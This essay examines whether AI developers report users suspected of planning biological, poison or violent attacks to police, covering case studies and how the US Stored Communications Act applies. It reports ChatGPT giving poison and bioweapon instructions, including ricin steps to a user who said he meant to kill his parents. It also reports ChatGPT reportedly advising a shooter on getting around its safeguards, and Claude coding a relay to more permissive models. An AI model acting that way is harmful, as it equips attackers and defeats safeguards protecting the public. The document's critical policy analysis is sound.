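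There is still a case for keeping imminence as the test for threats in general, because it limits referrals to situations that need urgent police action and spares the many people who write something vicious in anger but never act on it. If a developer dropped the test for biology without replacing it, its staff would have only the seriousness of the subject to go on, and every virology student would count as a serious case. A better test for biology would be evidence that a user intends harm and has taken a practical step towards it. A user who has said he wants to hurt people and then tries to buy materials or get into a laboratory is worth reporting, even if he is far from ready. OpenAI's word "egregious" leaves room for this approach, though the company has not said that this is what it means.

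None of these standards clearly fits the man from the packing plant. He has named a group of victims and a general method, but he has set no date and, as far as anyone knows, has no germ. OpenAI might investigate him in depth under its April wording, but the reviewer would struggle to call the harm imminent or two evenings of questions egregious. If he had used Claude, Anthropic could share his chats provided it honestly believed this was reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Neither company would break a published promise by not reporting him. If he came back a month later and asked how to order a culture in a false company name, OpenAI's biology wording would fit him far better, but the attack might still be too distant to count as imminent under the April wording.

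## What have developers done when they suspected biological misuse?

In most publicly known cases, the developer banned the user and, as far as outsiders know, did not tell the police or any government. OpenAI banned, but did not report, hundreds of ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons. Anthropic has published five cases and says it shared its findings with governments in one of them. Prosecutors have also used chatbot conversations as evidence in a few cases involving poisons or threats of poison, but the police seem to have found those conversations after they began investigating an alleged crime.

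### The users whom OpenAI banned

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. Some received instructions that a high-school student could have followed. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no federal statute required OpenAI to notify the authorities.

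OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons and that it sends such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If it followed that policy here, it must have concluded that none of the hundreds of users was a credible danger. That may be true, but the company may also have looked closely at only a few of them. Staff can ban someone for breaking the rules after reading a single question, but they need to know something about the person to judge whether a threat is credible.

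Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of these users meant harm. Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying that they were members of the public, not testers working for the company, although the newspaper did not fully explain how OpenAI detected them. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* that it is unconfirmed whether they were preparing crimes or seeing how the chatbot would react. Both accounts could be right, because members of the public can also test ChatGPT independently. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist behind the White House demonstration in 2023, still probes the leading chatbots, often under an assumed role, according to the MIT Media Lab. Some of the banned users also invented stories about their families to get an answer, so personal details in a chat might be false.

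According to this source, the users did not all get equally detailed answers, and the number who got the most dangerous ones is undisclosed. That number would help a good deal in judging OpenAI's decision, because it is reasonable to stop at a ban when the user was refused, but a user who received usable instructions still has them after the ban.

It is less clear how much OpenAI knew at the time about the quality of the answers. Experts in biology and terrorism who reviewed the exchanges later judged some answers "deadly accurate". But the company had earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI internally rated GPT-5, then its newest model, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. OpenAI still lowered the rating that autumn, and executives reportedly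 told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers.

In early 2026, a user asked ChatGPT how to make the poison ricin and said it was for killing their parents, according to 김 (2026), in *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. 이 mentions a user who spoke of harming family members, apparently the same person, among those OpenAI suspended without telling investigators. A reviewer reading the conversation would have seen a stated wish to kill, two identifiable victims and an answer that might have helped the user.

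### Anthropic's five cases

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described cases involving scientists who had bypassed the controls that block access to its models from unsupported regions. The company said it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform to develop biological weapons.

The table gives the main facts of each case. Anthropic said in its introduction that it had banned the users' accounts in all five cases, so the last column lists only what it added about each.

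| User and work | How Anthropic found the account | What Claude contributed | Further action reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers seeking a grant to alter a mosquito-borne virus, with the work planned at a military institute | The biology classifier blocked a request about the grant application | No answers to the blocked requests; later, editing of research documents and code for the platform the researchers used | Took down relay networks with partners; shared findings with affected AI labs and government authorities |
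| 2. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu | Not stated | Mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from weaker models | None |
| 3. A reseller's customer seeking a grant for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory | Not stated, though the reseller shared internet connections with a banned group of accounts | A complete draft application in about an hour | None |
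| 4. A researcher studying animal venoms in a state-supported programme | Not stated | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Gave evasion of regional limits as the reason for the ban |
| 5. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Not stated | Help with the research and with quarterly progress reports | Gave the same reason for the ban |

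The first case is the only one in which Anthropic says it told a government. It does not name the government or say whether it passed on anyone's identity, so the disclosure counts as intelligence sharing and may not have included a referral. Many of the scientists on the platform Anthropic uncovered were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. A government can do more with that information than with one blocked request, because it can ask what the institutions are working on and may be able to act against the companies that relay their traffic.

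The bans achieved little in this case. After the operator returned, Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, because the platform's developer presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The research on the virus also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it. Anthropic learned only from this later activity, after the first bans, that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It might have found this out sooner if it had watched the accounts for longer before banning them, but it would have been knowingly serving people it suspected.

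In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had provided limited help, but it was much more worried about the work itself. It took the exchanges as evidence of active laboratory programmes developing the know-how and materials needed to create pathogens with greater pandemic potential. Yet Anthropic mentions no contact with any government in its account of the case. It may have shared the information without saying so, since it wrote that it had fed its findings from all five cases into its "threat intelligence processes", but that phrase could refer to purely internal work.

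The poxvirus case was harder to interpret. The applicant wanted to identify a gene whose removal would weaken the virus, which is a normal aim in vaccine research, so the classifiers let the work through. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the plans for analysing the results. Anthropic banned the account, which would also have cut off the reseller's other customers. Anthropic does not describe those customers' work.

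The classifier largely did not interfere with the last two researchers' work, and Anthropic says it designed the classifier to allow this. It is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. The venom project had an explicit medical goal, including new painkillers, but some molecules in its catalogue acted on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher might have been hiding something sinister or protecting unpublished work.

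Anthropic banned these two for evading regional limits, which is fairly easy to establish, so it did not have to decide whether their work was dangerous. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, and Anthropic does not say whether it would have banned that person, reported them or left them alone.

Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could endanger them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't test the company's suspicions without the names. For example, a virologist who knew which military institute was involved might know that it mostly develops vaccines for soldiers.

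### Prosecutions in which the chats became evidence

Chatbot conversations are increasingly appearing in American courts, according to a Washington Post article summarised in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Two publicly known criminal cases relate to toxins, and there may well be others.

The first case is an alleged domestic poisoning in Charlotte, North Carolina. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) reports that detectives from its domestic violence unit arrested a school employee on 10 October 2025. The charges included attempted murder and contaminating food or drink. Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink* reports that her husband says he was poisoned on 12 July and 18 August 2025.

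Police allege that a woman put prescription drugs in her husband's drink. The case is partly biological because an officer also wrote in an affidavit, quoted by The Independent, that she had used ChatGPT to look up several natural toxins. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* quotes the arrest warrant, in which police said they had uncovered her plan through email, ChatGPT, Meta messages and Apple records. They had also collected evidence from her work space at home, including syringes and scales.

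A grand jury indicted her in October 2026 on charges including attempted first-degree murder, according to *美国男子起诉OpenAI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About a week earlier, her husband had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had failed to put in place safeguards that would have stopped the conversations. OpenAI said it had banned the user and provided information to law enforcement. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* describes the company as cooperating with the police.

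None of this shows when the ban happened or when OpenAI and the police were first in contact. OpenAI's wording would fit a company that had volunteered a warning or one that had only complied with a warrant. Compliance with a warrant seems more likely, because domestic violence detectives ran the investigation, they drew evidence from several companies' services, including ChatGPT, and the husband learned what his wife had typed only after the police had obtained her chats.

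In the second case, an Ohio man pleaded guilty after sending threats to more than 30 public officials. Many of his letters came with a powder he called ricin, according to Hoodline (2026). Surveillance cameras had filmed someone dropping letters at post offices from a car, and investigators traced him through its licence plate. The US Department of Justice says that a forensic review of his devices then revealed conversations in which he told ChatGPT that he had mailed threatening letters and asked what charges he could face and what federal prison would be like. Investigators therefore did not need OpenAI to alert them to these conversations.

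In *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, Phillips (2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man under the biological weapons statute. It is not known whether he had used an AI model, so his case is not evidence about whether developers report suspected misuse.

A developer's report can start a prosecution. A Florida woman faces up to 15 years in prison after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude as a mass-shooting threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). No prosecution over a pathogen or toxin is publicly known to have started this way. This may be because such cases are rarer, or because developers have been slower to report them. Prosecutors also don't always reveal how an investigation began.

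### Was it a mistake not to report?

For most of the ChatGPT users, OpenAI's decision not to call the police was probably right. A question about a poison is weak evidence that someone plans to use it and is rarely a crime in itself, so police would have had little to go on beyond a name and a disturbing question. Reporting hundreds of people for biology alone would also have been hard to manage, since OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases of any kind a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

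But OpenAI had options between reporting everyone and reporting no one. It could have checked whether any of the users who received usable instructions had also said they wanted to hurt somebody or tried to obtain materials. That would probably have left a small group for staff to investigate properly. If OpenAI did this and found nobody worth reporting, it could say so without revealing anything about individual users.

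The user who spoke of killing their parents should have been in that group, and not reporting them looks like a mistake. OpenAI's best defence is that the user may have been testing ChatGPT, since a tester might well add an outrageous motive to see whether the model would still answer. The company may also have had information about the account that made the threat less believable. It also broke no promise, because its published wording in early 2026 said only that it "may" contact the police.

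Those points would justify a quick investigation before a referral. They don't justify only banning the user, unless the investigation showed that the threat was not serious. If OpenAI reported a tester, the police would waste some time and the tester would have an unpleasant conversation with an officer. If it failed to report a real threat, two people might die after ChatGPT had helped their child poison them. There is a weaker case for referring the man from the packing plant, because he never said he would poison anyone and the model refused to help him.

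Pearl's account mentions no attack by any of the banned users. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was right, since ignoring a threat can be a bad decision even if nobody gets hurt. Likewise, it would be unfair to use the experts' alarming verdict on the answers to blame OpenAI if it had not seen that verdict when it banned the users. In the case of the parents, though, the reviewer could understand what the user had said without an expert's help.

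OpenAI might handle the same conversation differently today, since it now makes far more referrals in a quarter than it used to make in a year. It has not said whether those referrals include users who ask about poisons.

Anthropic's five cases require a different test, because reporting the scientists to their local police would have made little sense. In four of the cases, the state was supporting the research or had links to the laboratory, so the local authorities may already have known about the work or even commissioned it. Reporting a scientist could also have put that person in danger for using a foreign AI model or revealing confidential research. The remaining option was to tell another government about the institutes' work.

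By that standard, Anthropic had at least as much reason to report the bird flu case to a government as the case it did share. The plan concerned a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential and was at an early stage, so there was reason to share the information promptly, while other governments still had time to raise their concerns. If Anthropic told nobody until it published a summary with the countries removed, that would be hard to defend. Reporting the venom and toxin projects was less urgent because they involved nothing that could spread from person to person and were framed largely as medical research.

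In the first case, Claude's classifiers had blocked every request that prompted the investigation. OpenAI reported none of its banned users, even though ChatGPT had given some of them detailed instructions. In these examples, the help a user received seems to have had little influence on whether the developer told anyone. It ought to be one of the main considerations, because an answer may have brought the user closer to doing what they wanted, although even a blocked request shows what they want to do.

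Whether OpenAI made a mistake in the Charlotte case depends on when it noticed the conversations. If it banned the woman before the first alleged poisoning in July 2025 and told nobody, that would be a much more serious failure than anything the Journal described. If it first learned of her from the detectives, it never had to decide whether to report her, and the complaint would be that its monitoring missed her. Her husband alleges in his lawsuit that she asked about poisoning in at least 25 conversations, which would have given OpenAI many chances to notice her.

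According to the suit, the woman at first said she was researching poisons because she feared that her husband might kill her. A reviewer who saw those early conversations could reasonably have thought that she was the one in danger. If she was, a careless report might have put her at greater risk. The alleged plan became clearer only later, when her questions turned to her husband, which would have strengthened the case for contacting the police.

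The Ohio man's case would have been easy for a reviewer to judge, because he had admitted to a crime against identifiable people, which is better evidence than most reviewers will ever see. But the case would have been hard to notice, because his questions were about criminal charges and prison, which a biology classifier isn't designed to flag. A general monitor for violence might have caught his description of the threats. He was under arrest by May 2025, a month before OpenAI published its statement about notifying the police of egregious biological cases.

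Most of the queries that OpenAI described to the Journal concerned poisons, so the next serious case may well resemble the one in Charlotte more than a terrorist plot. The likely victim would then be a relative or partner, perhaps living with the user. Local police and doctors could use such a warning, because they would know whom to protect and could test for a poison if the victim was already ill.

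## What have the cases of threatened shootings changed?

Threatened and actual shootings have made developers much more willing to call the police. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would refer more than 800 cases a year, compared with at most 30 in a typical year before. More users and better detection may account for some of the rise. But OpenAI made its public wording on violence firmer only after a mass shooting by someone whose account it had banned without telling the police. Its wording on biology still dates from June 2025, so it is unclear how much more willing it is to report a user who asks about a pathogen.

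### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These systems scan for misuse, including signs that a user may be furthering violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Some of her posts described scenarios of gun violence, and OpenAI banned the account.

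Some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the Canadian police about her, The Wall Street Journal later reported, but the company decided against it. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, so the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

The disagreement was about privacy as well as danger. OpenAI had already judged the posts bad enough to cut off her access, and the police could have learned far more about her than the company could. But a referral would have given officers the private writing of a teenager who might have been making up stories. Two months later, OpenAI publicly cited privacy as its reason for not referring users who talked of harming themselves.

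After the ban, she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI told the police about the banned account only after the killings.

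Canadian politicians were furious with OpenAI. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, called the company to Ottawa and complained afterwards that it had presented no substantial new safety measures. He said he expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly instead of reviewing them internally. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked for a legal threshold for reporting, which he said would also protect companies from privacy complaints. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

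Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, was more cautious. paNOW quotes her as saying that police should investigate a real concern about people's safety even when the threat is not imminent. But she also said that police lack the capacity to receive every suspicion, and that it would be really hard to write a law that covers real concerns but leaves out mere suspicions. The debate has since moved to a federal bill, C-34.

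A company can't tell which warning signs are credible without reviewing them, which is a problem for Solomon's demand, however reasonable it sounds after a massacre. The facts better support the complaint that OpenAI reviewed this user, was worried enough to ban her, and then treated the ban as sufficient.

This shooting did not suit a test of imminence, though shootings are supposed to. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the killings, about as long as someone might spend on the early stages of a biological plot. OpenAI may well have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. The wording it adopted in April 2026 might not have changed the result, because it requires a risk that is both imminent and credible, and OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. How readily staff infer danger from incomplete evidence seems to have changed more than the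 wording has.

A call to the police might still have failed. Officers could have visited the teenager, been told she was writing fiction, and left. But they could have asked whether there were guns in the house and whether her school was worried about her, neither of which OpenAI could have learned from a chat.

### The lawsuits over silence

Families, survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. In September, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims against the company and Altman. British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). His government has since become a plaintiff.

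OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This is a reasonable argument about where to hold a trial, but it is awkward for OpenAI because the company kept its concerns to itself when those institutions could have put the chats in context.

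On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their public release on 8 December. She found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

The logs may widen the complaint to cover ChatGPT's answers as well as OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Corley wrote that a central issue is how the chatbot responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards and had praised an ammunition device she had made. If that is right, and if anyone at OpenAI had read those exchanges, the company had much more to tell the police than that a user had written violent scenes.

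In another suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Hoodline (2026), citing her lawyers' filings, reports that the reviewers then restored his access and did not warn any of those people.

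Doe's case is the closest of these to biology because of the flag. The reviewers may have asked whether he was building a weapon that could kill thousands, correctly decided that he wasn't, and missed the danger to one woman. This is a guess, but anyone who reviews biology flags could make the same mistake, because a would-be poisoner is more likely to target someone he knows.

In November 2025, Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse, with copies to the San Francisco police and the FBI. She says OpenAI acknowledged it but did not follow up. According to her complaint, police arrested the man in January 2026, and the four felony charges against him included assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat. A victim's account gives reviewers context they normally lack, so ignoring one would be harder to excuse than misreading a chat. But the police had the same notice, and a referral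 from OpenAI might not have made them act sooner.

These suits all fault OpenAI for telling too few people about dangerous users. A developer may face dozens of claims if it says nothing about a future killer, while reporting a harmless user risks bad publicity and perhaps a privacy complaint. This pressure may usefully push a company that referred so few cases to report more threats of violence. In biology it could easily do harm, because lawyers worried about liability might start reporting people for the subject of their questions.

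### When a report brought the police

Anthropic's report about a woman in Florida led to an arrest within days. Early on 26 September 2026, she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers read and reported them. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies detained her at home without incident and that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

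Anthropic's decision to report the user to the police looks right, judging by the messages alone. She had named a target and said she had a weapon, and officers could check whether she did. She told investigators she used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). That may be true, and a prosecutor would have to address it, but Anthropic could not have known this when it read the messages.

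The charge may matter for other users. The Florida statute covers written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so the messages are the alleged crime and the police don't have to find a plot. If the case goes to trial, her lawyer could argue that a remark typed to a chatbot threatens nobody, because no person was meant to read it. If a court rejected that argument, it would be easier to prosecute someone who told a chatbot outright that he was going to release a pathogen. The ruling would matter less to the man from the packing plant, who never made such a threat.

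An earlier case in San Francisco went more slowly and ended less clearly. On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the city's police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site that obtained the police report. The man told the Standard he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

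Anthropic said its safeguards had worked as intended, but the timing makes that hard to accept. If the company believed the threat, more than three days was far too long to wait, since a man with a rifle could have been at the office on Monday morning. If it spent the weekend establishing that he was probably harmless, the delay makes more sense, but then its report to police needed to say so. According to the Standard, Anthropic told officers that he intended to kill its employees.

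Anthropic was also the target, which makes its judgement harder to trust. A company may overreact to a threat against its own staff, or hesitate to go to the police because the report will end up in the newspapers. The same problem arose with a user in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent his messages and personal data to the FBI, and that police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

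OpenAI also reports users to the police. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and officers arrested him. Like the woman in Lee County, he had a specific target. The known cases probably make referrals look more accurate than they are, because reporters are more likely to cover an arrest than a police visit that turns out to be unwarranted.

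### What carries over to biology

The Tumbler Ridge case is the clearest evidence that banning an account doesn't stop the person behind it, and someone seeking help with a pathogen has even more time to open a second account. When a developer bans a user because it fears what they might do, and not just because they broke a rule, it should also decide whether to tell anyone and watch for a new account. In OpenAI's case, watching for a new account might have worked even though the decision about whether to tell anyone had failed.

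Laidlaw's standard also suits biology better than the imminence test, because it doesn't depend on how close an attack is. But deciding what makes a concern real is difficult. In Lee County, the user settled the question by naming a place and a gun. The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 gave no comparable indication. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said such research could lead to better vaccines or make the pathogen more dangerous.

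Speed matters less in most biological cases than in threatened shootings. A weekend's delay in San Francisco could have led to deaths, but it is usually worth taking a weekend to ask a biologist about a user's questions. The exception is a user who already has a toxin and an intended victim, so developers need someone on duty at weekends who can recognise such a case.

A police visit is also less informative in a biological case. Officers can recognize a rifle, so they learn something useful if they search a house and find none. A tube in a home freezer could contain almost anything, and a virologist may have good reason to keep a dangerous pathogen at the laboratory. Police would need a specialist with them, so a developer that reports such a case to a local station may be falsely reassured.

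Courts will also have trouble with the evidence. Corley left the conversations about explosives and other weapons out of the release, and told the two sides to propose a narrow way of filing them under seal. In a prosecution over a pathogen, the chats that best prove what the user learned could be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders would then find it hard to judge whether the developer was right to report the user.

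Police could still learn things about the man from the packing plant that no reviewer can. They could ask his former employer whether he had made threats at work, and ask the college whether he is enrolled in a biology course. If he is, most of the suspicion about his second evening disappears. But the college would then know the police had asked about him, which could affect an innocent student for years.

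## Does United States law allow a developer to report a user?

US law allows a developer to report a user to the police when it honestly believes that someone's life is in danger and that the report can't wait. Most suspected biological misuse is less urgent, and the law on those cases is unsettled. The answer depends on whether the main federal privacy statute covers chatbots and whether users consent to a report by accepting a company's terms.

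The Stored Communications Act of 1986, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, has rules on voluntary disclosure that forbid certain online services from knowingly giving anyone the contents of users' communications, or giving the government customers' records. The exceptions to these rules permit disclosure but don't require it. Van Dort notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) that OpenAI's silence about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States.

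### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The ban applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", as an email provider does. A remote computing service provides computer storage or processing to the public. If a chatbot is neither, its developer doesn't need an exception in the Act to give a conversation to the police.

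There is a good case that a chatbot is both an electronic communication service and a remote computing service. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) compares using a chatbot to visiting a website, where the user's device and a server send data to each other. US courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have counted search queries as protected contents. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and the model's answers qualify too. A chatbot also processes whatever the user sends, which is what a remote computing service does.

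The federal government seems to agree that the Act covers chatbots, though the evidence is thin. A Homeland Security investigator cited the Act in a warrant application for a ChatGPT user's data, but Pfefferkorn admits that the investigator may have copied the wording from an ordinary email warrant. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference thought the Act probably covered many chatbots, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

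One argument against coverage is that the developer is a party to the conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* says the Act does not apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. An email provider carries messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software and gets a reply from it. On this view, OpenAI is like someone who receives a letter and is free to show it to the police. But courts have protected search queries, even though a search engine also answers its users directly.

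A more serious argument is that the Stored Communications Act does not protect chats that developers use for their own purposes. In *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), a man accused of murdering his brother sought the brother's social media messages, and Snap and Meta argued that the Act forbade them to hand the messages over. The California Court of Appeal disagreed. The Act protects messages that a remote computing service holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, and those that an electronic communication service holds in transit or as a backup. Because Snap and Meta also used messages for their own business purposes, with their users' permission, the court held that the messages fell outside the Act. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trains its models on users' chats.

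Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, reply that no other court had held anything like this. They regard scanning for security threats and improving a service as part of running it, and note that Congress knew in 1986 that private companies would provide these services. According to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025. A state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal courts.

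The federal judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The judge did not rule that the Act can never apply, so another company, or OpenAI with better evidence, might succeed.

On balance, the Stored Communications Act seems to cover AI chats, because its definition of a remote computing service is broad and a chat can be at least as private as an email. The argument for coverage is stronger when a developer only processes a business customer's data than when it also trains on consumer chats. Pell and Salgado (2026) propose in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that Congress define "processing services" to fit modern systems, which could settle the question.

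Until then, a cautious developer will assume that the Act applies, because users can sue if it wrongly assumes otherwise, whereas the opposite mistake only means following some unnecessary rules. OpenAI appears to have been cautious, since its disclosure policy, in force since January 2026 and quoted by Van Dort, closely follows the Act's wording on emergencies.

### Consent through terms of service

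If the Act applies, a developer can disclose a user's messages only under one of its exceptions. Pell and Salgado argue that the list of exceptions is complete, because Congress included even an obvious one, which allows a message to be given to its intended recipient.

A provider may disclose a message with the "lawful consent" of the sender or an addressee. The subscriber can also consent if the provider is a remote computing service. A user planning a poisoning is unlikely to agree to being reported when asked, so consent would have to come from the terms the user accepted at sign-up.

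The Act's history offers some support for this. A 1986 House of Representatives report, which the California Court of Appeal quotes, concluded that when a service spells out its conditions for disclosure in rules available to users, "it would be appropriate to imply consent" to disclosures consistent with those rules. Courts sometimes accept this kind of consent in other disputes. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* describes a case in which a federal judge dismissed a claim because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened an account.

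If a company's terms are enough to permit a report, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy gives the company far more freedom to report users than the emergency exception does, because the policy does not require the harm to be urgent.

But there are good reasons to doubt that a company's terms can give it permission to disclose users' messages. Few people read them. If any company could get that permission by adding a paragraph to its terms, the emergency exception would hardly matter, yet Congress has amended it several times. A committee's report is also only evidence of what a statute means. And letting Meta analyse personal data is very different from letting it send private messages to the police.

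A court would probably find consent more readily if the terms were specific and hard to miss. A developer that wants to rely on consent should tell people when they sign up that it may report suspected work on biological weapons. Implied consent covers only what the terms describe, so if they mention only emergencies, the developer can't claim that users agreed to broader reporting.

Business accounts may be simpler because the subscriber is usually the employer. A drug company, for example, could consent to the disclosure of an employee's chats even if the employee objected.

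### The developer's own rights and property

A provider may disclose messages if this is "necessarily incident" to running its service or protecting its own rights or property. For example, a developer could show the police the messages of someone who had used a stolen access key. It could probably also show another company how a banned network was getting back in.

The exception does not mention public safety, so it does not cover a plan to poison a stranger. The word "necessarily" suggests that Congress also meant the exception to be too narrow to cover the damage to a developer's reputation, and therefore its business, from an attack planned with its model. If that damage counted, nearly any embarrassing message would qualify.

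### Messages found by accident

A provider may also give messages to a law enforcement agency, even without an emergency, if it "inadvertently obtained" them and they appear to pertain to the commission of a crime. Developers deliberately look for biological plots. If they found them by accident, this would be the most useful exception for reporting a slow plot.

An engineer who reads a confession to murder while fixing a fault has clearly come across it inadvertently. It would be odd to say the same of a company that builds a biology classifier, sets a threshold and pays staff to read what it flags, because the company was looking for what it found.

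A developer could argue that the Act's condition concerns how it *obtained* the messages, and that it obtained them inadvertently because the user sent them before any classifier ran. This reading fits the word "obtained" but gives "inadvertently" no effect. Every provider receives messages because users send them, so the condition would exclude nothing. The argument is stronger when the discovery is unexpected, for example if a reviewer checking a question about microbes finds an admission of fraud.

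The crime requirement is another obstacle, because a user who has only asked questions has probably not committed one. Congress created a separate exception for child abuse reports, so companies that scan for that material don't have to argue that they found it by accident.

### Emergencies

The emergency exception is the safest basis for a referral. It lets a provider give messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury to any person "requires disclosure without delay". Because the exception covers danger to "any person", the developer need not know who the victim would be.

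Congress has made this test easier to meet. In 2001 it required a provider to reasonably believe that there was an "immediate danger". In 2002 it replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped the word "immediate". The disclosure must now be urgent, but the attack need not be imminent. The Act therefore permits some reports that would not meet OpenAI's April 2026 standard of an imminent and credible risk. If OpenAI thought in June 2025 that the Tumbler Ridge teenager was dangerous but not planning an attack soon, the removal of "immediate" would have helped it justify a report to a US agency.

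A developer could report someone who is about to collect a dangerous culture, even if that person would need months to use it. But a year of suspicious reading probably would not qualify as an "emergency."

Good faith protects a developer that makes an honest mistake, but not one that has decided a user is harmless and reports him anyway to avoid bad publicity. Delay can also be awkward to explain. For example, the San Francisco user whom Anthropic reported could ask why the company needed to disclose without delay after waiting all weekend.

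The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", not a user's whole history. In a biological case, it would normally cover the model's answers, because the police need to know what help the user received. It would not cover chats about the user's marriage, unless the intended victim was the user's spouse.

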